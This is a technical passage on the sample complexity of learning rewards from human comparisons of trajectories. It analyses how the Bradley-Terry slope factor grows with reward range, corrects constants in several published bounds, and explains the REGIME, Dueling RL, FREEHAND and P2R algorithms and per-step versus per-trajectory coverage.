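A larger gap does have one advantage when the unknown is a penalty that applies many times. If two routes differ by k rug steps, their gap is kθ, so a small change in θ changes the gap by k times as much. The information about θ in each answer is therefore k²σ′(kθ). As k grows, the slope σ′(kθ) shrinks exponentially, which eventually outweighs the growth in k². With a true penalty of 1, measuring θ with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 answers when the routes differ by one step, 240 at two steps, 600 at five, 22,000 at ten and 120 million at twenty.

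These calculations show how many comparisons it takes to measure a large gap directly, but they do not prove that every learner needs that many to find a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss that matches their upper bound in its dependence on the number of features, the number of comparisons and the coverage. However, they construct the lower bound from problems with small reward gaps, and it does not contain κ. Their claim of optimality therefore treats κ as a constant and leaves open whether κ or κ² is the right factor for learning a policy. Whether a particular task requires measuring any large gap is a separate, practical question.

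### Where the horizon enters

The number of steps appears nowhere in the formula for κ. It matters only when longer trajectories allow larger differences in return.

In the room, every move earns 0 or 1, so the reward range equals the horizon. κ is 150 for a room 5 rows deep, 22,000 for a room 10 rows deep, and 4.9 × 10^8 for the 20-row room. Zhan and colleagues describe this as the case of dense rewards, where r_max grows linearly with H.

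Now suppose the owner cares only about where the robot finishes, and the reward is 1 for ending on bare floor and 0 for ending on the rug. The reward range is 1 and κ is 5.1, whether the robot makes 20 moves or 2,000.

Longer horizons can increase the number of comparisons in other ways, but by much less. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for data collected before any labelling, in which the number of comparisons is proportional to H⁵κ² when the regularisation parameter is set to its smallest allowed value. Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 multiplies H⁵ by 32 and, with dense rewards, κ² by about 485 million.

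The size of each reward matters as much as the number of steps, because the reward range is measured in units of the rater's noise. If one step can change the return by at most c units, then r_max is at most cH. A rug step is worth half a unit to the less attentive owner in the earlier example, so κ in the 20-row room is smaller by a factor of 22,000. Part of this gain is lost because the allowed error also shrinks in noise units. An error of half a rug step is now a quarter of a unit, which quadruples the number of answers needed. When the runs are this far apart in return, learning from the less attentive owner still takes thousands of times fewer answers.

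A single reward at the end can still have a large range. If a rater prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 99.99% of the time, the reward gap is 9.2 and κ is about 10,000. Chen and colleagues give questions with a unique correct solution as an example of such skewed preferences.

This dependence can be hard to see in published rates. The first theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues contains no explicit H because, as they explain, the horizon enters through B, their bound on the length of the feature vector that describes a trajectory. If the features add up over the steps, B can grow in proportion to H, and κ then grows exponentially with H. The rates in their abstract omit κ. Zhan and colleagues describe the number of labels in their reward-agnostic method as polynomial in the horizon, although the formula also contains κ². They later acknowledge the exponential dependence as their reason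 for turning to action comparisons. A reader who takes a rate from an abstract should check whether it treats κ as a constant.

### Why the printed constants differ

In each of these analyses, the slope factor should be 2 + e^x + e^(−x), where x is the largest possible gap. The papers bound that gap in different ways, and some of the printed formulas do not match the papers' definitions. In the table, L is the maximum length of the feature vector for one state and action, and B is the maximum length of the reward weight vector.

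| Analysis | Largest gap | Printed slope factor | Value from the sigmoid's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, offline | r_max | of order e^(r_max) | 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max) |
| Chen and colleagues | R_max | of order e^(R_max) | 2 + e^(R_max) + e^(−R_max) |
| Zhan and colleagues, reward-agnostic | r_max | 2 + e^(2r_max) + e^(−2r_max) | 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max) |
| Zhu and colleagues, one step | 2LB | 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB) | 2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB) |
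| Zhu and colleagues, trajectories | 2HLB | 2 + e^(−2HLB) | 2 + e^(2HLB) + e^(−2HLB) |

The offline analysis and the paper by Chen and colleagues agree, although they place the rewards differently. Returns run from 0 to r_max in the offline analysis, while rewards run from −R_max/2 to R_max/2 in Chen and colleagues' paper, so the largest gap is again R_max. The expression exp(2r_max) also appears in the offline paper, but there it describes how the number of labels grows, and the 2 comes from squaring κ.

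The reward-agnostic paper by Zhan and colleagues has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent of κ. It defines κ as the largest value of 1/σ′(x) for gaps up to r_max, which gives e^(r_max), but it prints e^(2r_max). The printed formula would be right if returns could run from −r_max to r_max. A later section gives the growth as exp(r_max), which matches the definition. The theorem still holds because the larger value is a valid upper bound, but using that value greatly inflates the estimated number of comparisons. With a reward range of 10, κ² is about 4.9 × 10^8 by the definition and 2.4 × 10^17 by the printed formula.

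Zhu and colleagues limit the lengths of the feature and weight vectors instead of the range of returns. A reward is the inner product of these two vectors, so it lies between −LB and LB, and two rewards can differ by 2LB. Their single-step lemma has LB in the exponent, but its proof uses 2LB. The definition of κ by Pacchiano and colleagues seems to have the same problem. It covers feature vectors of length up to B, but the difference between two such vectors can have length 2B.

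The lemma for trajectories appears to omit a term. As printed, it gives the smallest slope as 1/(2 + e^(−2HLB)), which always lies between 1/3 and 1/2, but the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. The printed value would also remove the exponential growth in the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues state that the result reduces to the single-step lemma when H = 1, which requires adding e^(2HLB) to the denominator.

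Even with the term restored, using limits on vector lengths can greatly overestimate the number of comparisons needed. Suppose one feature describes each move in the room, equal to 1 on the rug and 0 elsewhere, and its weight is −1. Then L and B are both 1, and the limit on the gap is 2HLB = 40. The true range is 20, because the limit allows for features as low as −1, which never occur. The slope factor is 4.9 × 10^8 with the true range and 2.4 × 10^17 with the limit. Zhan and colleagues make a similar comparison in the offline paper, where their guarantee grows as exp(2r_max) and the earlier one by Zhu and colleagues grows as exp(4BR), where R is the limit on the length of a feature vector. An estimate of the number of comparisons should use the actual range of returns, in units of the rater's noise.

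## How to tell whether the exponential cost applies to a given problem

The slope factor κ describes the most lopsided pair that could occur. The exponential dependence on reward range affects a project only if returns span many units of rater noise, the task depends on the size of large gaps, and raters mostly see lopsided pairs. A designer can check these conditions in that order before buying many labels, then watch the answers for signs of saturation.

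### Put the rewards in units of rater noise

With the noise written out, the Bradley-Terry model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

where β is the noise scale. In the 20-row room, returns run from 0 to 20 and β is 1. Dividing every reward by 20 makes returns run from 0 to 1, but β also falls to 0.05. Every probability stays the same, and κ is still 4.9 × 10^8. Someone who rescales the rewards and leaves β at 1 has described a different owner, who prefers a spotless run to one spent entirely on the rug only 73% of the time.

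*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) keeps β as an explicit parameter. The constant in its guarantee for noisy labels depends only on the ratio of β to the spread of the true rewards.

Researchers can estimate the reward range in a real project by starting with a small difference that raters judge inconsistently. If raters prefer the route with one fewer step on the rug with probability p, that step is worth ln(p/(1 − p)) units. At 73% it is worth 1 unit, so 20 steps are worth 20 units if the harm adds up. Comparing the best run with the worst would not reveal this range, because it would take hundreds of millions of answers before a rater preferred the worst run.

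Many published guarantees fix the range by assumption. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study algorithms that act on the current reward estimate without a bonus for trying uncertain options. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a sigmoid with no noise parameter, so the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time. The sigmoid's slope is then at least 1/(2e), or 0.18. Their offline guarantee needs a number of comparisons proportional to

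η e^(2η + 1) / ε

where a larger η lets the policy move further from a fixed reference policy. The "+1" in the exponent is all that remains of the slope factor.

Even that remainder is too small, because the proof multiplies the squared error in probability by 2e to get the squared error in reward, when it should multiply by (2e)². *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) uses the correct factor of 4e², about 30, and includes it in the unstated constant of its theorem. With a reward range of 10, the same step would need a factor of κ², about 490 million.

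A guarantee can also depend on the reward range through η, even when the range does not appear explicitly. The learned policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by e^(η × reward) and rescales them to sum to 1. If rewards run from 0 to r_max instead of 0 to 1, the factor e^(2η) in these guarantees becomes e^(2η r_max). This second exponential comes from how far the policy moves from the reference policy, not from saturation. Wang, Hong and Wang remove it with an algorithm that deliberately compares uncertain options, but their proof still relies on rewards between 0 and 1.

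By contrast, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) does not fix the reward range. It gives κ as roughly e^(2S), which exceeds 22,000 at S = 5, where reward gaps reach 10. For any guarantee, a reader can work out the highest win probability its assumptions allow and compare it with how often raters prefer an excellent run to a terrible one.

### Decide whether the task needs sizes or only an order

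Suppose three runs have returns of 0, 10 and 11, in noise units. The reward range is 11 and κ is about 60,000. Most of the size of κ is irrelevant to finding the best run.

When raters compare the two good runs directly, they prefer the better one 73% of the time. A test at the 5% significance level with 80% power needs about 35 labels to establish which is better. If raters instead compare each good run with the poor one, the poor run beats the run worth 10 in 4.5 of every 100,000 comparisons and the run worth 11 in 1.7 of every 100,000. Detecting that difference at the same significance level and power takes about 590,000 labels per pair, or nearly 1.2 million in total. In those labels, the poor run would win only about 27 times against the run worth 10 and about 10 times against the run worth 11.

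A large range does not make ranking hard, because the poor run loses to both good ones almost every time and a few labels are enough to discard it.

Aouad and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. They derive an upper bound on how much reward a learner can gain by choosing among responses with normally distributed values. The bound grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. It is the same for Bradley-Terry labels and for error-free labels, which give only the order of the responses. A simple procedure comes within a constant factor of the bound. It takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once, and chooses the response that wins most often.

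Another test of the relationship used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and smaller models learned from the labels. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The task in this test is to choose among finished responses to a single prompt, which only requires ranking them.

When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking of runs is not enough to choose between policies. Suppose policy X always produces a run worth 10, while policy Y produces a run worth 11 with probability 95% and a run worth 0 otherwise. Y's expected return is 10.45, so Y is better. If the poor run were worth −20, the ranking would be the same, but Y's expected return would be 9.45 and X would be better. Even if raters comparing the runs directly never prefer the poor run to the run worth 10, it takes about 66,000 labels to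 rule out a gap of 10 at the 5% level.

One way to avoid needing most of these labels is to measure the large gap as a chain of small ones. If runs worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 are available, raters can compare each run with the next one up, starting from 0 and ending at 10. The sum of the five estimated gaps has a standard error of 0.5 after about 950 labels in total, whereas comparing 0 with 10 directly takes 88,000. The chain needs intermediate runs, which may not exist when the poor outcome is, say, a patient's death.

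The other way is to have raters compare the policies instead of their outcomes. A rater who understands both gambles sees a gap of 0.45 in expected reward and prefers Y 61% of the time, so about 160 labels are enough to choose between them. This works only if the rater weighs the probabilities correctly.

Reward sizes also matter when a designer reuses the fitted reward in a new environment, or when one reward function must trade off several features. In the room example, which of two routes the owner prefers might depend on whether a rug step is worse than three seconds of delay. Close comparisons between rug steps and delays can determine that exchange rate, so no one needs to compare a spotless run with a disastrous one.

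### Find out which pairs raters will see

Fixed data sets rarely consist entirely of the most lopsided pair, although the worst-case proofs assume they do. The precision of the estimate depends on the slopes of the pairs collected. If half the pairs have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 10, the average slope is about 0.1. The lopsided half adds almost no information, so the data set needs about twice as many comparisons as one made only of close pairs, far less than the worst-case factor of 22,000.

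This average is informative only if the close pairs concern the feature in question. A thousand close comparisons between fast and slow robots give no information about the harm of falling downstairs if every fall is compared with a perfect run. The designer should therefore compute the average separately for each feature that affects the final decision.

When the learner chooses the pairs as it goes, the most detailed results come from *logistic bandits*, where a learner repeatedly picks an action and receives a yes or no. The chance of a yes is the sigmoid of the action's value. This is similar to comparing every run with the same fixed run. *Regret* measures performance as the total loss compared with always choosing the best action.

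Early guarantees for T rounds and d unknown features grew as κd√T. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to d√T plus a term proportional to κd², ignoring logarithms, by using the slope at each action instead of the worst slope for every action. As a result, κ no longer multiplies the √T term, which dominates when T is large.

*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) gives algorithms whose long-run regret grows as d√(T/κ*), where κ* is one divided by the slope at the best action, and proves a matching lower bound. Long-run regret is therefore lower when the curve is flatter at the best action. Before that, the learner goes through an early phase whose length depends on how often it picks "detrimental" actions, which are both poor and uninformative. This phase is short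 for many natural sets of actions, but in the worst case the regret again includes the κd² term.

The exponential cost still applies for someone who cares about return, because these results measure regret by the number of yes answers lost. Faury and colleagues explain that the unknown values remain hard to estimate where the sigmoid is flat, but errors there hardly change the chance of a yes. In the three-run example, suppose the poor run is the fixed opponent and a learner picks the run worth 10 for a million rounds. Compared with always picking the run worth 11, the learner loses about 29 wins, which is almost perfect by this measure, but it also loses a million units of return.

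Counting lost wins suits problems where a positive response is itself the goal. Faury and colleagues give the example of predicting clicks on web pages, where a click probability of 1 in 1,000 already makes κ about 1,000. A designer who instead wants a robot to collect more reward has to convert lost wins back into lost return.

The conversion factor from win probability to return depends on the opponent. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures wins against the best option and proves that the loss in return is at most the loss in win probability divided by the smallest slope of σ. With a range of 10, that bound gives a factor of 22,000, but the true factor is at most about 20. An option that is g units worse than the best loses σ(g) − 1/2 in win probability against it, and the ratio of g to this loss is greatest at the largest gap, where it is 10/0.49995. A large loss in return therefore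 always comes with a large loss in win probability against a strong opponent. Against the poor run, the same ratio for the two good runs is about 35,000.

The number of rounds, T, matters even for lost wins. Abeille and colleagues note that the earlier bound stops depending on κ only once T exceeds roughly κ². At a range of 10, that is about 490 million answers, far more than a human labelling project can collect.

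Later work reduces the dependence on κ in some cases. Mason, Jun and Jain (2022), in *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits*, choose the first questions more carefully and prove that the κ in the early term can fall to log²κ for some problems. When κ is 22,000, log²κ is 100. For comparisons between two options scored by a neural network, *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) improves the regret bound from order κ√T to order √(κT). The number of rounds needed to reach a given average loss then grows as κ instead of κ², which is much smaller but still exponential in the reward range.

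Whether the exponential cost applies depends partly on where the second option in each pair comes from. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing it from a weak reference policy, because the learned policy, as it improves, wins almost every comparison even when its own response is far from the best. The greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues draws its second response from such a policy. Their analysis does not reveal the problem because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a range too small for one response to win almost every comparison. If both options come from the current policy, the reward gap between them usually shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent.

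### Read the answers for signs of saturation

The simplest sign is a win rate near 100% against a fixed opponent. If both options come from the same policy, however, the first option wins about half the time however lopsided the individual pairs are. The designer then needs repeated labels. When two raters independently answer the same pair, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice the sigmoid's slope. Half the disagreement rate therefore estimates the average slope. Raters disagree on 50% of pairs with no gap, 21% at a gap of 2 and 1.3% at a gap of 5. (Lasting differences in taste also cause disagreement, so this estimate can make the pairs look more informative than they are.)

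Asking about the same pair many times gives only a lower limit on a large reward gap. Twenty unanimous answers show, with 95% confidence, that the gap is at least 1.8. A hundred raise the limit to 3.5, and a thousand to 5.8.

Another sign is a fitted reward that keeps growing during training while its accuracy on new pairs stays the same. This happens when one option always wins, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two rewards grows. When gradient ascent with small steps fits a single gap of this kind, every tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 units, so the final gap depends on when training stopped. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes that raters should compare options that are fairly close in reward, because the formula that converts probabilities into rewards diverges near 0 and 1.

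Designers often stop this growth with *regularisation*, a penalty on large values. This makes the estimate finite, but the penalty may determine it instead of the data. The table shows the estimated gap after 100 comparisons when the algorithm subtracts λ/2 times the squared gap from the log-likelihood.

| Penalty strength λ | Better option wins 73 of 100 | Better option wins 100 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
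| 1 | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 7.2 |

Changing the penalty weight λ by a factor of 100 barely changes the estimate for the close pair, but it doubles the estimate for the lopsided one. A designer can run the same test on a full reward model by refitting it with a penalty ten times weaker. If the preferred policy changes, the comparisons were not enough to determine it.

### Allow for a floor on rater errors

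Real raters make some errors however obvious the better option is. If they answer at random a fraction ρ of the time, the win probability becomes

P(A preferred to B) = (1 − ρ) σ(R(A) − R(B)) + ρ/2

If raters answer 10% of comparisons at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, those answers hide the usual signs of saturation. Win rates never pass 95%, raters disagree on nearly 10% of even the most obvious pairs, and the fitted rewards stop growing. A designer who calculates κ from a top win rate of 95% gets about 21, whatever the true reward range is.

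The floor also increases the number of labels needed for lopsided pairs far more than for close ones. In the three-run example, comparing the two good runs directly takes about 43 labels with the floor instead of 35, while comparing each good run with the poor one takes about 1.1 billion instead of 590,000.

Adding these easy comparisons can make the estimate much worse if the model ignores the floor, because the fit then treats a 95% win rate as a gap of 2.9, even if the true gap is 20. Suppose the true penalty for a rug step is 1, and the owner answers at random 10% of the time. Fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to 100 pairs that differ by one rug step gives a penalty of about 0.89. Adding 100 pairs that differ by 20 steps, in which the owner picks the cleaner run 95 times, lowers the estimate to about 0.16. Under the ordinary model, five wrong answers at a gap of 20 are practically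 impossible, so the fit shrinks the penalty until they become plausible.

Fitting the formula with ρ prevents this. The 20-step pairs then determine ρ and have almost no effect on the penalty. Five upsets in 100 obvious pairs give an estimate of 10% for ρ, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

To tell a floor on the error rate from a small reward range, the designer can plot the win rate against a difference that is easy to count, such as the number of rug steps. With a true penalty of 1 and 10% random answers, the cleaner route wins 71% of the time when the routes differ by one step, 84% at two, 93% at four and 95% at eight or more. A curve that levels off below 100% as the difference keeps growing indicates random errors. The rising part of the curve shows how many noise units each step is worth.

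## Collecting and learning from trajectory comparisons

A designer who compares whole runs still has to choose which runs to record and how to turn the answers into a policy. The main algorithms either choose every pair in advance, use earlier answers to choose later pairs, or are limited to existing recordings.

### REGIME: choosing every pair in advance

Zhan and colleagues call their reward-agnostic method REGIME. It assumes that d known features describe each step and that the step's reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The algorithm works as follows:

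1. Explore the environment without any reward, and estimate how likely each next state is after each action.
2. Use this model to predict the average features of every policy. Choose the two policies whose predicted features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and repeat until there are N pairs.
3. Record one trajectory from each policy, and have raters label all N pairs.
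4. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood, and return the policy with the highest predicted reward.

The second step scores each pair of policies with the formula

score = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here x is the difference between the two policies' predicted features, and Σ is a matrix that records what earlier pairs have covered. Σ starts as λ times the identity matrix, and each chosen pair adds xxᵀ to it.

Suppose the owner of the 20-row room may dislike both rug steps and delay. The robot has three policies: a quick run on bare floor (clean), a quick run entirely on the rug (rug), and a run on bare floor that takes 10 seconds longer (slow). With λ set to 1 to keep the numbers simple, the scores are:

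| Pair | Difference | Score at the start | After the first choice | After the second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and slow | 20 rug steps, 10 seconds | 22.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean and rug | 20 rug steps | 20.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean and slow | 10 seconds | 10.0 | 8.9 | 1.4 |

REGIME first picks the pair rug and slow, which differ in both features. That pair's score then drops sharply, so the algorithm picks clean and rug second, and clean and slow third. These comparisons cover both features, and the algorithm chose them without any information about the owner's preferences.

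The example also shows that the rule favours the most lopsided pairs, which produce saturated answers, because the score rises with the size of the difference. A designer who has run a short pilot can fix this by allowing only pairs that differ by a few noise units. But the pilot ties the recordings to one owner's taste, so they may suit another owner less well.

### What REGIME guarantees

Theorem 1 of the REGIME paper says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected return is within ε of the best in the policy class if the number of labelled pairs is at least of order

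N = λ κ² B² R² H⁴ d² log(1/δ) / ε²

ignoring further logarithms. The symbols are:

- N is the number of pairs, each with one answer.
- λ is the starting value in Σ, which must be at least 4HR².
- κ is the slope factor.
- R is the maximum length of the feature vector for one step (a length, not a return).
- B is the maximum length of the weight vector for one step.
- H is the horizon and d is the number of features per step.

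The theorem also requires an accurate model of the environment. For every policy, the error in the predicted next-state probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits, must be at most ε / (6BR√(H⁵ d log N)). With H = 20, an allowed loss of 1 and the other quantities equal to 1, this is below one in 10,000 even without the log N term. Learning such an accurate model takes many environment interactions but no human answers.

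The formula describes how the number of labels grows, but it is a poor guide to how many to collect. With the same values, λB²R²H⁴ is 12.8 million. Even if κ were 4, its minimum, the formula would give about 200 million labels. The number is this large partly because the theorem allows every step to have its own weights, so a rug step in row 3 could matter more than one in row 12. A designer who knows that the penalty is the same everywhere has one unknown instead of 20.

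The size of the policy class does not appear in the formula. The number of interactions usually depends on the number of states, but Zhan and colleagues remove this dependence for *linear* environments, where the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Their version for this case estimates each policy's average features directly, without a full model. The number of exploratory runs it needs is proportional to H⁹d⁵/ε² times a term for the size of the policy class, and the number of labels stays the same.

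### Dueling RL: using earlier answers

The algorithm in *Dueling RL*, by Pacchiano and colleagues, collects one comparison per round. It refits the weights to all answers so far and discards every policy that another policy clearly beats, allowing for uncertainty. From the remaining policies, it picks the two whose average features differ most in poorly covered directions. It runs each once, and the rater judges which run is better.

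Dueling RL's selection rule resembles REGIME's, but it applies the rule to a shrinking set of good policies. This suits a robot that is already at work, because Pacchiano and colleagues measure the total reward lost while learning. REGIME will record very poor runs if they are informative. However, Dueling RL needs the rater to be available in every round.

Zhan and colleagues compare the two methods in an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, leaving out B, R and H:

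| Method | Trajectory pairs | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling RL | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²)/ε² | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²)/ε² |
| REGIME | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

In Dueling RL, the runs that teach the learner about the environment also consume labels. REGIME learns about the environment separately, so it saves labels but not trajectories. (The text of the paper also promises fewer trajectories, but the two printed counts are equal.)

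Dividing one label count by the other gives the size of the saving:

1 + |S|²|A| / (κ²d)

A room 20 rows deep and 10 squares wide has 200 states. With three actions, |S|²|A| is 120,000. With one feature and a reward range of 2, Dueling RL's formula gives about 1,300 times as many labels as REGIME's. The ratio falls to about 6 at a range of 5, and the two counts are nearly equal at a range of 10. REGIME's advantage is large when the environment is complicated and the comparisons are close. When comparisons are lopsided, κ² dominates both counts, so separating exploration from labelling saves almost no labels. These are ratios of upper bounds, so actual performance could differ.

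### FREEHAND: learning from a fixed set of recordings

In the offline setting, the learner cannot choose which pairs to compare. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm for this setting, FREEHAND, fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and then keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the best. It assigns each policy its lowest score under any of these reward functions and returns the policy with the highest assigned score.

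Suppose the recordings cover route A well and route B barely. Across the reward functions that fit the data, A's value relative to the average recorded run ranges from 1.8 to 2.2, while B's ranges from −4 to 6. The best-fitting reward function puts A at 2 and B at 3, so an ordinary planner that uses it takes B. FREEHAND compares the lowest values, 1.8 and −4, and takes A.

Comparisons reveal only differences in return, so FREEHAND makes its scores relative by subtracting the average reward of a reference set of runs. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded runs as this set, because the learned policy is then, with high probability, at least as good as the average recorded run.

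The guarantee is the offline bound derived earlier. With M distinguishable reward functions and N comparisons, the loss compared with any target policy is at most of order

C κ √(log(M/δ) / N)

The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of two errors over all wrong candidate reward functions, or zero if no ratio is positive. The numerator is the reward function's average error on the return gap between the target policy and the reference, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. C is large when a reward function can fit the recorded pairs well and still be badly wrong about the target policy.

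The data need to cover only the target well. FREEHAND chooses the policy whose lowest score across the candidate rewards is highest, so the learned policy's lowest score is at least as high as the target's. The true reward is very likely to be among the candidates, so the learned policy's true score is at least its lowest score. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the target's true score and its lowest score, which depends only on how well the data cover the target.

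Saturated answers leave a wide set of candidate rewards. Suppose 100 raters unanimously prefer a clean run to a run entirely on the rug, and the margin ζ is 3. The set then keeps every penalty from about 0.17 per rug step up to the designer's upper limit. If the recorded runs spend a few steps on the rug, FREEHAND evaluates a shortcut across the rug using the highest penalty and a slow detour around it using the lowest. It may therefore reject both and stay close to the recorded runs.

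When the environment's dynamics are also unknown, FREEHAND keeps a set of plausible dynamics as well and plans against the worst combination. This adds a second term to the bound, of order

H r_max C_P √(log(H M_P/δ) / N)

C_P and M_P are the coverage and complexity of the dynamics. The term contains no κ because the learner observes state transitions directly in the recordings rather than inferring them through the sigmoid.

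Finding the best policy under the worst candidate reward is computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict margin with a penalty on rewards that fit the answers badly. Training can then alternate between two neural networks, one that improves the policy and one that searches for a reward that fits the answers but under which the policy scores poorly.

### P2R: asking only when the reward is uncertain

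A third approach leaves exploration to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues put a program called the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) between this algorithm and the rater. Whenever the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R responds as follows:

1. It checks its set of plausible reward functions. If they nearly agree on the reward of τ, it returns that value without asking anyone.
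2. Otherwise, it asks the rater m times to compare τ with a fixed trajectory τ₀.
3. It finds the reward gap at which the sigmoid matches the observed win rate, and returns this gap as the reward.
4. It removes the reward functions that do not fit the new value.

The fixed trajectory τ₀ comes from running a random policy once at the start, so every new trajectory is compared with the same, probably poor, run. As the learner improves, the gap in reward between its trajectories and τ₀ grows, and the answers saturate, almost always favoring the new trajectory.

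Suppose the true gap is 10, the horizon H is 20 and P2R repeats the comparison 1,000 times. There is a 96% chance that all 1,000 answers agree. No finite gap gives a win rate of 100%, so P2R returns the largest gap it allows, which is H, and records a reward of 20 instead of 10.

The theorem prevents this by making m very large. It assumes that the sigmoid's slope is at least α for every gap between −H and H, and the number of queries is then of order

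d_R² / (α² g(ε)²)

Here d_R is the *eluder dimension*, which measures how many times a learner can mispredict a new trajectory before it knows the reward function. If the reward is linear in d features, d_R is about d. g(ε) is the reward error that the reinforcement learning algorithm can tolerate and still end within ε of the best policy. For linear rewards on whole trajectories, one version in the paper needs about d³/(α²ε²) queries.

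For the Bradley-Terry model, Wang and colleagues give α as proportional to η e^(−ηH), where η is the number of noise units per unit of reward. The number of queries therefore grows exponentially with H, as e^(2ηH). If returns differ by much less than H, a designer can instead use the slope over the true range.

According to the paper, learning from preferences is little or no harder than learning from rewards. This is accurate for the number of environment interactions, because P2R uses exactly as many as the algorithm it is used with, but it is accurate for the number of human labels only if α is not tiny.

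P2R also needs the m answers about a pair to be independent. One person asked the same question a thousand times will remember their first answer, so the designer needs many raters with the same values. In an extension, a rater ranks many copies of the same two items at once, which in theory divides the number of queries by up to m. But Wang and colleagues think a person is unlikely to rank each pair of copies independently.

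They also argue against REGIME's approach of learning the full reward before any reinforcement learning, because collecting suitable runs is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. REGIME's extra interactions are a sensible tradeoff when simulation takes little compute and raters are expensive.

### Coverage, a second cost of long runs

Learning over a long horizon can require a lot of data even when the reward range is small. For example, a robot might move through a corridor with 20 gates, each with a left and a right opening that lead to the same place. In the recordings, the robot tossed a coin at each gate to choose an opening. The target policy always goes left.

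*Per-step coverage* compares how often the target and the recordings take a given action in a given state. The target goes left at every gate and the recordings do so half the time, so the largest ratio is 2. *Per-trajectory coverage* makes the same comparison for complete runs. The target always produces the all-left run and the recordings do so once in 2²⁰ runs, so the ratio is 1,048,576.

Proposition 2 in the FREEHAND paper states the general case: per-trajectory coverage can be C^H when per-step coverage is C. The corridor shows this exactly if the recorded robot goes left with probability 1/C at each gate. (The printed proof uses a more extreme example, in which the recordings never contain the target's run and the ratio is infinite.)

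C^H matters if the reward can be any function of the complete run. If the owner gives a bonus only for going left at all 20 gates, the learner has to see such a run, and a coin-tossing robot produces one about once in a million runs. If the reward is a sum over the gates, the learner can work out the value of the all-left run from other runs. FREEHAND's guarantee accounts for this, because its C² is at most the per-trajectory ratio and can be much smaller. In the corridor with 20 separate unknown gate values, C² is only 10.

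An additive reward and good per-step coverage are still not enough. Theorem 2 in the FREEHAND paper proves this with an example that needs only two gates. Half of the recorded runs go left and then right, and the other half go right and then left. There are two possible owners:

- The first owner gives 1 point for each left opening and 0 for each right opening.
- The second owner gives 0 points for each left opening and 1 for each right opening.

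Every recorded run earns exactly 1 point from either owner, so each comparison is equally likely to favor either run, and no number of comparisons can show which owner the robot has. The best policy for each owner earns 2 points, but any policy averages at least 1 point less than that with one of the two owners. A learner that saw the reward at each gate could identify the owner after one run.

Per-step coverage is good here, since each opening at each gate appears in half the runs. The worst per-step ratio is 2 for every policy, including the target, so per-step coverage of more policies would not help. Zhan and colleagues conclude that feedback on whole trajectories is intrinsically harder to learn from than feedback on steps.

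REGIME would avoid this problem. Its rule might first select left-right against right-left, but that pair leaves one direction uncovered, so it would next select left-left against right-right. The rater's answers to the second pair identify the owner.

### When per-step coverage is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compare *outcome supervision*, where the learner sees only the total reward of each run, with *process supervision*, where it sees the reward at every step. Their Theorem 1 fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals. For any policy π, the error in its estimated return is at most of order

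H^(3/2) √(C_π log(M/δ) / N)

where C_π is the per-step coverage of π and N is the number of recorded runs. There is no C^H. Outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial in the horizon.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how the recordings were made. Jia and colleagues assume that all the recordings came from a single *Markov* policy, whose choice at each step depends only on the current state. In the two-gate example, the second choice is always the opposite of the first. No Markov policy could have produced those runs, because the robot's state at the second gate doesn't include which opening it used at the first. A Markov policy that goes left half the time at each gate also produces left-left and right-right. The first owner prefers left-left to right-right 88% of the time, and the second owner has the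 opposite preference.

The proof extends this idea to long runs. Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within each recorded run, for example +1 early and −1 late, and so go undetected. But if many recorded runs pass through the same state and their errors before it vary, the later errors cannot cancel all of them, because a Markov policy's later choices do not depend on how it reached that state. Some recorded runs would then have a large total error, which would have shown up in the fit. So at every often-visited state, the error up to that point must be nearly the same in every run. The target policy visits the remaining states at most C times as often as the recordings do. Together, these steps give the key lemma that the mean squared error under the target policy is at most about H³C times the error on the recordings.

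In the 20-gate corridor, H³C is 16,000. This is far below 2²⁰, although still much more than the 10 from the direct calculation.

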